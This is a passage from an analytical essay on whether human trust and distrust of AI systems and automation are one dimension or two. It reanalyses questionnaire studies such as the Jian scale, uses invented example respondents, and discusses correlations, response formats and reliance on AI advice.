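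The easiest test is to change the order of the items. If half the participants get the distrust items last, those who stop reading early will answer the distrust items carelessly instead of the trust items. If all 12 items come in random order, a careless person is more likely to notice that some are favorable and others unfavorable. If the second factor is weaker in the random-order version, it is partly due to item position, but even if it stays just as strong, it could still come from wording.

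### Careless people and people with mixed attitudes

Removing careless respondents from the data can distort a test of whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two. Schmitt and Stults advise researchers to delete anyone whose answers conflict after reverse-coding. Their example is a person who mostly answers 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale but has 2s and 3s on the reversed items. Before reversal those were 6s and 5s, so on the Jian scale this person would have high trust and high distrust. The advice works if the questionnaire measures one dimension, but when that is the question under study, it removes the people whose answers would support the two-dimension view.

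Wright and colleagues applied a rule of this kind. They deleted any questionnaire with the same answer to all 12 items. They also deleted "contradictory answers", which meant that at least three of the first five answers were the same as at least four of the last seven. Three invented respondents show how the second rule works:

| Respondent | Items 1 to 5 | Items 6 to 12 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
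| Newcomer with no opinion | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 | Deleted |
| User with mixed experience | 5, 5, 5, 6, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 4 | Deleted |
| User with mixed experience and more suspicion | 6, 6, 6, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 4 | Kept |

The rule can remove both people who neither trust nor distrust and people who do both, two groups that a single score does not distinguish. It also depends on exact matches, so it keeps someone with equally mixed attitudes whose most common answers are 6 and 5.

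Wright and colleagues removed 101 of the 604 questionnaires, leaving 503. They removed questionnaires for contradictory, incomplete or very fast answers, or because a stand-in for a missing participant had filled in the form. They do not report how many they removed for contradictory answers. Ninety-five of the 101 came from a single study, the only one with stand-ins.

Deleting the answers of people who respond to trust and distrust items alike makes trust and distrust look more like opposites. Yet Wright and colleagues still found two factors, which correlated at −.56 in the full data and at −.69 when each person contributed only one questionnaire. Blatant carelessness is therefore unlikely to fully explain the second factor, although the deletions would not remove milder habits of agreeing with items. The remaining data also cannot show how many people trust and distrust a system at once,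 because some of their answers may have been deleted.

Keeping every respondent in the data does not solve the problem either. High ratings on both trust and distrust items may come from someone who answers carelessly, agrees with everything, or has strong reasons both to trust and to distrust. Middling ratings are just as ambiguous. Scharowski and Perrig borrow the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it, and might give neutral or slightly positive answers to a questionnaire about suicide. Someone with no opinion could give the same answers.

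Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by identifying careless people without checking whether their trust and distrust answers conflict. They can use instructed items, response times, or a pair of statements that nobody could sincerely accept together, such as "I have used this system before" and "I have never used this system". Researchers can also vary the system. Careless people should be about as common among users of a consistently good chatbot as among users of one that writes well but invents references. If high ratings on both trust and distrust items are much more common in the second group, carelessness cannot explain the difference.

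## How strong a negative correlation one dimension predicts

Even without careless answers or a habit of agreeing, trust and distrust scores that measured exact opposites would usually correlate well short of −1. Scharowski and colleagues, however, treat the gap between their correlation of −.70 and −1 as evidence for two dimensions. Psychologists who study mood debated for decades the same kind of gap in the correlation between pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, argued that the correlation a single dimension predicts depends on the response format, the choice of items and the period the questions cover. Measurement error then weakens the observed correlation.

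### Measurement error

Random error pulls any correlation toward zero, because errors in the trust ratings are unrelated to errors in the distrust ratings. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that is not random error. *I'm Less and Less Happy until Finally I'm Sad* (Barchard and Russell, 2020) uses the correction as one step of a test for opposites.

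Scharowski and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items. With these as the reliabilities, the correction gives:

−.70 / √(.94 × .88) = −.70 / .91 = −.77

Correcting for unreliability moves the 95% confidence interval from −.72 to −.68 to −.79 to −.75. Random error therefore explains only about a quarter of the distance between −.70 and −1. The correction may be too small, because near-synonyms such as "dependable" and "reliable" can raise alpha above the true reliability. If the true reliabilities were .80 and .75, the corrected correlation would be −.90.

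How much a correction of this size matters depends on the cutoff researchers use. Tellegen, Watson and Clark proposed in 1994 that correlations from −1 to −.71 indicate opposites and those from −.70 to 0 indicate independence. By that rule, trust and distrust count as independent before the correction and as opposites after it. Russell and Carroll's reply to their critics, *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (1999), points out that Watson and Tellegen did not follow the rule themselves, since they described correlations averaging −.61 as clear evidence of a single dimension.

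The same exchange weakens the analogy that Scharowski and colleagues draw with positive and negative affect. The standard positive and negative affect scales measure energetic states, such as enthusiasm and nervousness respectively, but the opposite of enthusiasm is closer to gloom than to nervousness. In 1999, Watson and Tellegen agreed that pleasant and unpleasant feelings form one dimension and renamed their two scales "positive activation" and "negative activation".

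### Items that start at "not at all"

Response format can affect the correlation much more than random error does, because a lowest rating of "not at all" can hide differences between people just as extreme items do. Suppose happiness and sadness are two halves of one line, and a questionnaire asks "How happy are you?" and "How sad are you?", each rated from "not at all" to "extremely". Each question then distinguishes people only on its own half of the line.

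Russell and Carroll calculated the correlation this produces when people's positions on the line are normally distributed around the neutral point and they answer without error. Call a person's position *B*, with a standard deviation of 1. The happiness rating is *B* when *B* is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sadness rating is −*B* when *B* is negative and 0 otherwise. Both ratings average about .399. Their product is always 0 because one of them is always 0, so their covariance is 0 − .399 × .399, or about −.159. Each rating has a variance of about .341, so the correlation is −.159 divided by .341, or about −.467.

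So perfect opposites, measured perfectly, can correlate at less than half of −1. The value changes when the two questions leave a gap in the middle of the line or overlap there. Barchard, Carroll and colleagues, in *Supplement A*, to their 2024 article *Testing Bipolarity*, simulated such cases:

| Share of the line each question covers | People at the bottom of each scale | Correlation of true opposites |
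|---|---|---|
| 40% (gap in the middle) | 60% | −.33 |
| 50% | 50% | −.47 |
| 80% (overlap in the middle) | 20% | −.88 |
| 90% (overlap in the middle) | 10% | −.96 |
| 100% | 0% | −1.00 |

The correlation is also weaker when the two questions cover unequal shares of the line. If one covers 90% and the other covers the remaining 10%, true opposites correlate at −.36.

According to Russell and Carroll, most earlier tests of mood had two incompatible requirements. They required separate questions that each start at zero, because a single scale from "sad" to "happy" assumes that the two are opposites, but they also required a correlation near −1, which such questions cannot produce. Yik (2007), in *Culture gender and the bipolarity of momentary affect*, concludes that for practical purposes any observed correlation between −.47 and −1 is highly consistent with opposites. Carroll (2000), in *The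 psychometrics of a bipolar valence activation model of self-reported affect*, tested the reasoning on judgments of hot and cold as well as happy and sad, and found that opposites that each span the whole line give different results in factor analysis from opposites that split it between them, though both kinds lie on one dimension.

This doesn't prove that happiness and sadness are one dimension. Replication Index's *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (2023) still describes the question as unresolved. The one-dimension view is also hard to refute because it allows a wide range of correlations. In Barchard and Russell's example, the observed correlation is −.32 among 400 people, with modest reliabilities and many ratings of zero. After they allow for the sample size, the reliabilities, and the zeros, the result is consistent with perfect opposites, but also with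 an underlying correlation of only −.55.

### How people read the bottom of the Jian scale

This argument seems to apply to the Jian scale. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* defines a unipolar scale as one that runs from the zero point of a concept to one of its poles, and the Jian scale's labels, "not at all" and "extremely", fit that definition.

But respondents cannot all have used the scale in this way. If they had, and trust and distrust were two halves of one line, everyone with a trust score above 1 would have a distrust score of exactly 1. Viewers of the accurate chatbot had an average distrust score of 2.31. Even if every distrustful viewer scored the maximum of 7, at least 22% of the group would have to be distrustful, and they would all have a trust score of 1. The other 78% would then need to average about 5.6 on trust for the group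 to reach its actual mean of 4.57. The standard deviation of trust in such a group would be at least 1.9, but the published figure is 1.27. Many viewers must therefore have rated both kinds of item above the minimum.

Respondents who answered 4 to both trust and distrust statements may have had some trust and some distrust, as the two-dimension view holds, or they may have treated 1 as the opposite of the statement, which makes 4 the neutral answer. Russell and Carroll found that such scales are often ambiguous, because respondents don't know whether the low end means neutrality or the opposite feeling. Barchard and Russell (2020), in *Why Factor Analyses with Negatively Keyed Items Fail*, give the example that people may disagree with "I like cats" because they dislike cats, are allergic to them or have no feelings about them.

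The table shows the ratings that result if people interpret a rating of 1 differently. Each column is a position on a single line from strong distrust (−3) to strong trust (3), and each cell gives a trust rating followed by a distrust rating.

| Meaning of a 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | 1, 7 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 6, 2 | 7, 1 |
| None at all | 1, 7 | 1, 5 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 5, 1 | 7, 1 |

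As with the moderate and extreme statements about honesty, the correlation is −1 in the first row and −.58 in the second. The −.58 is stronger than −.467 because these seven people are spread evenly rather than clustered around the middle. For all 14 people together, the correlation is −.62 and the two ratings add up to 6.7 on average. In the video study, the correlation was −.70 and the sum was about 7, so one attitude and two readings of the scale can come close to both figures.

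Barchard and Russell suggest removing the ambiguity by asking first whether the person likes cats at all, and then how much. Researchers using the Jian scale could similarly ask "Do you suspect this system of anything?" and then how strongly. They would then know what the lowest rating means and could use statistical methods that allow for many people choosing it.

### Differences between systems and differences between people

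The −.70 correlation also combines differences between videos with differences between viewers of the same video, so it may not hold among viewers who watched the same one. For example, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 12 because both increase with age, but they are only weakly correlated among children of the same age.

Scharowski and colleagues do not report the −.46 for viewers of the same video, but it follows from their means, standard deviations and group sizes:

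1. The overall average is 3.18 for trust and 3.74 for distrust. The variance between videos is the average squared distance of the four group means from these values, weighted by group size.
2. The variance within videos is the weighted average of the four squared standard deviations. Adding the two variances gives the total.
3. Multiplying −.70 by the two total standard deviations, 1.71 and 1.77, gives the total covariance, −2.12.
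4. The covariance between videos comes from the group means and is −1.34. Subtracting it from the total leaves −0.78 within videos.

| | Trust variance | Distrust variance | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the four videos | 1.35 | 1.34 | −1.34 | −.997 |
| Among viewers of the same video | 1.59 | 1.78 | −0.78 | −.46 |
| All responses | 2.94 | 3.12 | −2.12 | −.70 |

The reconstruction closely matches other published results. It implies that differences between the videos account for 46% of the variation in trust and 43% of the variation in distrust, and the effects that Scharowski and colleagues report add up to about 45% and 42%. Rounding in the −.70 could move the −.46 by about .01 in either direction. Across the confidence interval for the −.70, the −.46 would range from −.43 to −.50. That range is approximate because each person contributed two responses, which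 are not independent. The −.46 is also an average over four videos, and the correlation may be stronger for some than for others.

The correlation of −.997 is based on only four points, which mostly form two groups, the good systems and the bad ones. Any two ratings that depend mainly on whether a system works would correlate at nearly 1 or −1 here. Still, a value this extreme was not inevitable, since the four averages for trust and for perceived risk correlate at only about −.80. That correlation is weaker because people also rated vehicles as riskier than chatbots. Distrust did not depend on the type of system in this way.

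The 20-person experiment that Wright and colleagues reanalyzed shows a similar pattern across four versions of the agent, which differed in how it explained itself and learned from people. Average trust ranged from 4.50 to 5.16 and average distrust from 2.14 to 2.55, and the two sets of averages correlate at −.996. The differences between versions are small, though, and the differences in distrust were not significant. Across people, trust and distrust were significantly correlated for three versions but not for the fourth, which had the lowest trust and the highest distrust.

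*Valence bias arises from both positive and negative responses to ambiguous stimuli* reports an even larger contrast outside research on trust. Participants rated faces, scenes and words separately for how positive and how negative they were. Average positive ratings were highest for positive stimuli and lowest for negative ones, and average negative ratings showed the opposite pattern. But across people, the positive and negative ratings of ambiguous stimuli correlated at only −.12.

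### Can one dimension explain the −.46?

The −.46 is almost the same as the −.467 that Russell and Carroll derived for perfect opposites, but only by coincidence. Their value assumes that opinions center on the neutral point and that everyone takes the lowest rating to mean "none", and neither is true for viewers of a single video.

Random error does not explain the correlation of −.46 either. Scores vary less among people who saw the same video, so the same amount of error is a larger share of the variation, and the reliabilities fall to about .89 for trust and .79 for distrust. Correcting for this strengthens the correlation only to −.55.

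The correlation also weakens somewhat when many people have the lowest possible score on one scale. Viewers of a failing system, for example, may mostly have the lowest trust score while still differing in distrust. But if half of them had the lowest trust score and all of them had different distrust scores, true opposites would still correlate at about −.86, or −.72 with random error included.

Differences in how people read the scale could explain the rest of the gap. In the table of 14 people, those with attitudes from 0 to 3 have a neutral or favorable view, like most people who watch a system that works. Their trust and distrust ratings correlate at only −.03, although each person's ratings both come from a single attitude. The correlation is this weak because those who take 1 to mean "none" never rate distrust above 1, while those who take it to mean "the opposite" give higher ratings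 than the first group on both scales when their attitude is near neutral.

The one-dimension view can therefore explain the weak correlation only if people use the scale in different ways, either because they read it differently or because some agree more readily than others. On the two-dimension view, the correlation is weak because trust and distrust are separate dimensions. The correlation alone doesn't establish either explanation, but the first is easy to test by changing the response format.

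In either case, a single score describes differences between systems better than differences between people. If trust and distrust are put on the same scale and weighted equally, one score captures over 99% of the variation between the four videos' averages and about 73% of the variation among viewers of the same video. Using one score therefore loses almost no information about which of these four systems people prefer, but it may lose a good deal about why two users of the same system behave differently.

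### Systems, people and occasions

The two views make different predictions depending on what researchers compare:

| Comparison | One-dimension view | Two-dimension view |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings of different systems | Close to −1 for any set of systems | Close to −1 only if no system gives people strong reasons for both attitudes, or for neither |
| Different people rating the same system | Close to −1 after allowing for error and response format | Weaker, because some people are high on both or low on both |
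| The same person on different occasions | Distrust falls whenever trust rises | Either can change while the other stays the same |

The results for the four videos belong in the first row and fit both views, because none of the videos showed a system with mixed performance. The correlation of −.46 belongs in the second row and favors two dimensions, though the doubts about how people read the scale still apply.

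There is little evidence on the third row. In Wright and colleagues' data, the factor correlation weakened from −.69 to −.56 when they included repeated questionnaires. This could mean that trust and distrust are less strongly correlated within a person over time than between people. But the larger data set gives more weight to people who filled in many questionnaires, and 13 people in one study supplied 109 of the 503 questionnaires.

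Averaging ratings over many occasions can completely hide an opposite relationship between trust and distrust. Suppose two people use a chatbot that works well on half of all days, and neither ever trusts and distrusts it at the same time. The first reacts mildly, rating trust 3 and distrust 1 on good days and the reverse on bad days. The second reacts strongly, rating trust 7 and distrust 1 on good days and the reverse on bad days. Over a month, the first averages 2 on both scales and the second averages 4 on both, so the person with more trust also has more distrust. Russell and Carroll conclude that any correlation between such averages is compatible with a single dimension. The problem hardly affects ratings made just after a short video, but it does affect surveys about a chatbot people have used for months.

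The video study could also provide better evidence on changes within a person, because everyone rated one good system and one bad one. Researchers could subtract each person's ratings of the bad system from their ratings of the good one and correlate the differences in trust with the differences in distrust. They would need to do this separately for people who saw the good chatbot and people who saw the good vehicle. Any habit that raises a person's ratings of both systems equally, such as agreeing with every statement, would cancel out, so it could not explain a correlation that was still far from −1 after correction for measurement error.

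## Whether trust and distrust have different causes and effects

Trust and distrust scores that correlate at −.46 or −.70 overlap substantially but not completely. To find out whether the remaining difference matters, researchers have to examine what changes each score and what each predicts. If distrust is trust reversed, anything that raises one should lower the other equally, and both should predict the same behavior equally well, with opposite signs. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies expected the two attitudes to have different causes and consequences. McKnight and Choudhury, in *Distrust and Trust in B2C E-Commerce*, look for such differences as a further test, after checking that the two sets of items are statistically distinct. They expect differences of degree, because trust and distrust are strongly correlated.

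### What counts as a difference

Two invented events show what researchers should look for in people's ratings of a chatbot:

| Event | Change in trust score | Change in distrust score |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes its answers more accurate | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| A newspaper reveals that its maker sells users' conversations | −0.1 | +1.2 |

The update moves the trust and distrust scores by the same amount, as the one-dimension view predicts. The news story raises distrust but hardly changes trust, which is harder to explain if the two are a single attitude.

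Predictions are harder to interpret because trust and distrust overlap. Suppose trust correlates at .40 with how often people follow the chatbot's advice, and distrust has no influence of its own. If trust and distrust correlate at −.70, distrust will still correlate with following the advice at −.28 (−.70 × .40). A weaker correlation for distrust is therefore poor evidence that distrust is a separate attitude, since the distrust score may just be a less accurate measure of the attitude that the trust score measures.

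Evidence that trust and distrust are separate is more convincing when trust predicts one outcome better and distrust predicts another better. A less accurate measure would do worse on both outcomes, so a difference in accuracy alone can't explain this pattern. Min and Zickar found it for coworkers, with trust linked to helping and distrust to harming. The nearest equivalent for AI is the set of correlations with emotions that Scharowski and colleagues reported.

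Researchers also have to test whether a factor's correlations with trust and distrust differ from each other, not only whether each differs from zero. In the 20-person experiment that Wright and colleagues reanalyzed, perceived errors were significantly related to trust more often than to distrust. Suppose the two correlations in one part of the experiment were .50 and .40 in size, just on either side of the threshold for significance. If trust and distrust correlate at −.60, a test of the difference between the .50 and .40 correlations gives a p-value of about .6, so chance could easily explain the difference. The weaker correlation would have to fall to about .10 before the difference became significant.

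### Website features

Researchers who study online shopping have reported different causes for trust and distrust. *Trust and distrust on the web* (Seckler, Heinz and colleagues, 2015) examines people's accounts of websites they had trusted or distrusted. Distrust came mostly from problems with a site's graphics and structure, while trust came mostly from social factors such as reviews and friends' recommendations. *Consumer trust and distrust* (2010) also reports that particular design features affect trust and distrust differently.

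In a field study in Hong Kong, 324 people rated two sites that sold cameras and other digital products. The better they rated a site's basic functions, the less they distrusted it (a coefficient of −.48). Their ratings of extras, such as customization and expert tips, were more closely related to trust (.57) than to distrust. In the researchers' view, shoppers expect links to work, so working links don't make them trust a site more, but broken links on the payment page make them wary.

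A single attitude can produce the same pattern if people take the lowest rating to mean "none". In the example below, two shoppers start out neutral on a line from strong distrust (−3) to strong trust (3). The ratings follow the same rule as in the earlier table of seven people.

| What the shopper finds | Attitude | Trust rating | Distrust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken payment links | Falls from 0 to −2 | Stays at 1 | Rises from 1 to 5 |
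| Useful photography tips | Rises from 0 to 2 | Rises from 1 to 5 | Stays at 1 |

Broken links seem to affect only distrust, and tips only trust, even though each shopper has a single attitude. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by showing some shoppers a site with both broken links and tips. The trust and distrust ratings should both be high if shoppers have two attitudes, but near 1 if they have a single attitude, because the two effects would cancel.

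Studies also disagree about what causes distrust. Yang, Sia and Ou (2015), in *Identify the antecedents of distrust in a website*, surveyed 283 people and traced distrust to interface design, missing safeguards and a lack of recognition by third parties. Their finding on interface design agrees with that of Seckler and colleagues, but third-party recognition had no significant effect in the Hong Kong study. Yang and colleagues tested only the causes of distrust, so their results can't show that the same features leave trust unchanged.

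### How an agent explains itself

After finding two factors in their 503 questionnaires, Wright and colleagues asked whether separate scores reveal more about an experiment than a single score does. The 20 participants worked with an agent that classified people in a simulated environment as possible threats and learned from the participants' input. Each participant used four versions of the agent for about 16 minutes each and filled in the Jian scale after each one. The last three columns follow from the published averages:

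| What the agent did | Trust | Distrust | Trust minus distrust | Trust plus distrust | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no reasons | 4.67 | 2.42 | 2.25 | 7.09 | 5.05 |
| Gave its reasons | 4.97 | 2.23 | 2.74 | 7.20 | 5.30 |
| Gave its reasons and showed what it had inferred from the person's input | 5.16 | 2.14 | 3.02 | 7.30 | 5.45 |
| Gave its reasons and had the person fill in missing ones | 4.50 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 7.05 | 4.90 |

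With the single score, the difference between versions had a p-value of .051, just above the usual .05 threshold. Wright and colleagues then analyzed trust and distrust as separate scores and found a significant interaction between version and score type. They consider this an insight that the single score would have missed.

An interaction here means that the gap between trust and distrust changed from one version to another. The single score, (7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)) / 12, depends on almost the same gap but gives trust slightly more weight. Whenever trust falls and distrust rises, the gap narrows and the single score drops, so the one-dimension view also predicts the interaction.

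The same analysis included a result that could have counted against one dimension. If the versions had changed trust and distrust by anything other than equal and opposite amounts, the sum of the two would have changed. Wright and colleagues found no sign of this (F < 1). They describe this as transparency having no effect on trust, but adding trust to unreversed distrust cancels out equal and opposite changes. With only 20 people, the test could have missed a moderate departure from that pattern.

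Separating the scores also made differences between versions harder to detect. The single score was significantly lower for the last version than for the second and third. The trust score was only marginally lower for the last version than for the third, and the distrust score did not differ significantly between any versions. This would be expected if both sets of items measure one attitude, because averaging more items reduces random error.

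Average trust and distrust also mirrored each other in the much larger video study by Scharowski and colleagues. No experiment with the Jian scale has yet produced a clear case like the invented news story.

### The Jian scale and the Chancey scale

The best evidence that distrust behaves differently comes from a comparison of two questionnaires. Yamani and colleagues combined data from four flight-simulator experiments with 129 students. The students steered with a joystick while an imperfect alarm monitored the aircraft's systems. They filled in the Jian scale and a trust scale by Chancey and colleagues, which follows Lee and See's theory and covers three subjects:

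- **Performance:** what the automation does, for example how reliable it is.
- **Process:** how it works, and whether that suits the situation.
- **Purpose:** why its designers built it.

The trust factor of the Jian scale predicted all three outcomes, with small to medium effects, but the distrust factor predicted none. If distrust were the reverse of trust, it should have predicted them almost as well, with the opposite sign. Yamani and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are probably separate constructs and that researchers should be wary of averaging their scores.

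However, the scales also differ in content. Most of the distrust items are about deception, suspicion and harm, while much of the Chancey scale is about how well the alarm works and how understandable it is. A student who hears a false alarm has reason to think the system unreliable but little reason to think it deceptive. The alarm's failures were also random, so they did not suggest bad intent. The result may therefore show that suspicion of deceit differs from doubts about performance, and a supporter of the one-dimension view can accept that difference.

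Two measures of trust can also respond differently to the same change. In one of the four experiments, a harder steering task lowered ratings on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. In another, students who had three tasks instead of two gave higher ratings on the Jian scale but similar ones on the Chancey scale. Even within the Chancey scale, a harder task in one experiment lowered ratings of performance and process but not of purpose. If every such difference proved that there was a separate attitude, trust itself would be several attitudes.

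Researchers could separate attitude from subject by writing both trust and distrust items on each of the three subjects. For instance, "I expect the alarm to miss faults" would be a distrust item about performance. Wildman and colleagues did something similar for coworkers, including items about competence and intent in both their trust and distrust scales.

### Newer questionnaires

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) describes a questionnaire with five trust items and five distrust items, closely matched in content and all about one piece of health advice from an AI. A language model wrote 60 candidate items from definitions of trust and distrust, and the researchers cut them to ten using software and expert ratings. They then tested the items on 385 people in the UK.

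A two-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of .98, and significantly better than a one-factor model. But the factors correlated at −.84, and the two scores had nearly opposite correlations with most other measures:

| Other measure | Trust score | Distrust score |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | .67 | −.66 |
| General tendency to trust technology | .53 | −.46 |
| How smoothly the person read | .19 | −.18 |
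| Belief in one's own abilities | .13 | −.11 |
| Mental demand of the task | −.14 | .25 |

Only mental demand departs much from the mirror pattern. Its correlation is −.14 with trust and .25 with distrust, and this difference in size is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). People who found the task more demanding tended to be more distrustful, but they were not less trusting to the same degree. A habit of giving high ratings would also produce this result. If the true correlations were −.195 and .195, a habit that added .055 to both would produce the published values. Ratings of physical demand and time pressure show the same small shift.

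Matching the content thus removed most of the difference between trust and distrust, but it may have removed too much. One TAIGHA trust item is about feeling comfortable following the advice, and one distrust item is about feeling uncomfortable following it. Items that nearly negate each other leave little room to detect a separate attitude. Items about different subjects, however, make trust and distrust look separate even if they are not. A fair test needs distrust items that cover the same subject as the trust items but do more than negate them.

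In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a trust scale with more than 1,500 people in China and the United States and confirmed its structure with another 1,426. The scale has four factors: affective trust (closeness to the AI), competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Four of the five perceived-risk items are distrust items from the Jian scale in their original wording, and the fifth says that interacting with AI is risky. Sun and colleagues interpret this factor as distrust.

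Distrust's correlations with the other factors vary a lot in size, from .60 for competence trust to .46 for benevolence and integrity and only .27 for affective trust. Distrust is about as closely related to competence trust as affective trust is (.59). Its weak link with affective trust is unsurprising, because someone can have no suspicions about an AI and still not treat it as a close friend.

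Sun and colleagues also report that people who trust strangers more have more affective and competence trust in AI, while perceived risk is unrelated to trust in strangers. They take this as support for separate attitudes, but they do not test whether the correlations differ. In a sample of 1,426, a correlation of .06 is significant and one of .04 is not. Trust in strangers correlated only .12 with the scale as a whole, so the differences may be very small.

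The scale in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) has no distrust items, so it cannot test the distinction directly, but it offers a useful comparison. Its ten favorably worded items form three factors, about capability, relationships and transparency. A one-factor model fitted the answers of 479 people badly, with a CFI of .767, compared with .967 for three factors. One factor fitted worse here than Scharowski and colleagues found with the Jian scale (.887), even though none of the Chinese scale's items expresses distrust.

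The three factors also had different links with behavior. When Lai and colleagues entered all three scores together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes. This is because people score high on transparency by saying they would trust AI more if it explained itself or gave sources, and people who say this may not trust it much now. The content of the items can therefore produce both poor fit for one factor and different links with behavior, with no distrust involved.

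Biermann, Otten and Ziefle (2023), in *Understanding Trust in Automation*, also report distinct dimensions of trust and distrust that are linked to different personal characteristics. But they ran separate factor analyses on the trust items and the distrust items, so the two kinds of item could not have ended up on the same factor. Their items also concern what the words mean, such as whether distrust comes from experience. Among the 90 respondents, agreement with one group of these statements about distrust correlated positively (.47) with trust in self-driving shuttles, so those statements do not measure distrust of shuttles.

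### Intentions to buy and use

Studies differ on whether trust or distrust has more effect on what people intend to do online. Benamati, Serva and Fuller (2006), in *Are Trust and Distrust Distinct Constructs?*, surveyed over 500 students about online banking. Distrust lowered their intention to use it, but "trust overwhelmed distrust". In the Hong Kong study, distrust was more strongly related to intention to buy than trust was, with coefficients of −.39 and .18.

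Banks and camera shops may really differ in this respect. But when trust and distrust scores are strongly correlated, their separate coefficients are imprecise, because few people are high on one without being low on the other. A correlation of −.80 makes the uncertainty in each coefficient about two thirds larger than it would be with uncorrelated scores. A somewhat different sample can shift much of the apparent influence from one attitude to the other.

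McKnight and Choudhury tested a larger set of intentions by asking 405 students about a website that sells legal advice. Trust and distrust tended to predict different outcomes. But the researchers had made the distrust items by negating trust items and adding negative emotion, and they had also made negative versions of the outcomes. For example, they measured both willingness and unwillingness to follow the site's advice.

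McKnight and Choudhury expected distrust to predict negative outcomes better than trust does because negative concepts correlate more with other negative concepts. Effects of wording, such as a habit of agreeing with statements, would produce the same pattern. It is therefore weak evidence for two dimensions if trust better predicts favorable outcomes and distrust better predicts unfavorable ones. Their finding that distrust was important for willingness to share information and to buy is more informative, because those outcomes are favorably worded. But they had predicted that trust would predict these two outcomes no better than distrust, and the one-dimension view also predicts equal strength.

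### Reliance on AI

For safety, the most important outcome is whether people follow an AI when they should not. The TAIGHA study recorded participants' decisions as well as their attitudes. Participants read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and waiting at home. They then saw an AI's advice and chose again. For the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's advice, the researchers counted a switch to its recommendation as reliance.

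Reliance correlated at .35 with trust and at −.19 with distrust. If trust and distrust correlated at −.79 in this group, as they did in the whole sample, trust was a significantly better predictor of reliance (p is about .002). Averaging trust and reversed distrust with equal weights would lower the correlation with reliance from .35 to about .29.

The researchers do not report whether distrust predicts reliance among people with equal trust, but the published correlations allow an estimate. Trust alone explains about 12% of the variation in reliance, and trust and distrust together explain about 14%, which is not a significant improvement. Unexpectedly, among people with equal trust, the more distrustful ones relied on the AI slightly more. A similar reversal appeared in Min and Zickar's data on harmful acts. People who readily agree with statements may rate both trust and distrust items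 highly and also readily accept advice.

Trust was more closely related to reliance, and distrust to mental demand, so these two outcomes do form a crossover. A less accurate distrust score could not explain both results, but a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could. Timing is another problem, because participants filled in the questionnaire after their second choice, and several trust items ask how they feel about following or relying on the advice. Someone who has just followed the advice is likely to report feeling good about doing so.

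Distrust might better predict whether people check an AI's answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a study of people who checked facts with an AI's help. Those who trusted the AI more followed its recommendations more often (correlation .43) and used the underlying evidence less (−.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

Here one trust score predicted both behaviors, with opposite signs. But the analysis did not include a distrust score, so it can't show whether distrust would have predicted the use of evidence better. Checking is also not always a sign of distrust, since the council employees were both trusting and vigilant. Researchers could measure both attitudes after people have used a system for a while, and then record how often those people follow its next answers and how often they check them. If trust mainly predicted following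 and distrust mainly predicted checking, a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items would be a much less plausible explanation, because neither behavior is a questionnaire rating.

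## Whether one person can trust and distrust the same system at once

If further studies confirmed that trust mainly predicts following an AI's answers and distrust mainly predicts checking them, trust and distrust would be separate variables. Even so, there might be nobody who has a lot of both. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies make the stronger claim that one person can hold both attitudes strongly at the same time.

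### What two factors leave open

As an earlier example showed, newcomers, satisfied users and disappointed users can together produce two factors although none of them holds both attitudes. Here two invented people from each group rate a chatbot from 1 to 7:

| Respondent | Reliable | Confident | Suspicious | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Newcomer B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
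| Satisfied user A | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Satisfied user B | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Disappointed user A | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Disappointed user B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The two trust items correlate with each other at .91, and so do the two distrust items. Trust items correlate with distrust items at only −.46 to −.49, so a factor analysis would produce two clear factors.

Replacing every rating with 8 minus that rating makes the satisfied and disappointed users swap places, while the newcomers now give 6s and 7s to all four items. A third of the sample now has both high trust and high distrust. But all the correlations stay the same, because reversing both items in a pair does not change their correlation. Since factor analysis starts from the correlations, the loadings and fit indices stay the same too.

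Researchers therefore can't learn from a factor analysis, however large, how many people trust and distrust a system at once. They need to look at each person's two scores and then find out what the person had in mind.

### Four kinds of mixed attitude

A user who says that she trusts a chatbot and is also suspicious of it could be in any of four situations:

| What is mixed | Example |
|---|---|
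| Tasks | She trusts it to write emails but expects it to invent references. |
| System and maker | She finds its answers accurate but suspects the company of selling her conversations. |
| Times | She trusted it last month but has distrusted it since it gave her a false answer. |
| Feelings about one task at one moment | She is about to ask it for a drug dose and feels both reassured by its record and alarmed. |

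More specific questions resolve the first three cases. If researchers ask a user how much she trusts the chatbot with references, the company with her data, or the chatbot today, she can answer each question on a single scale from distrust to trust. Only the user asking about the drug dose might need two ratings for one question.

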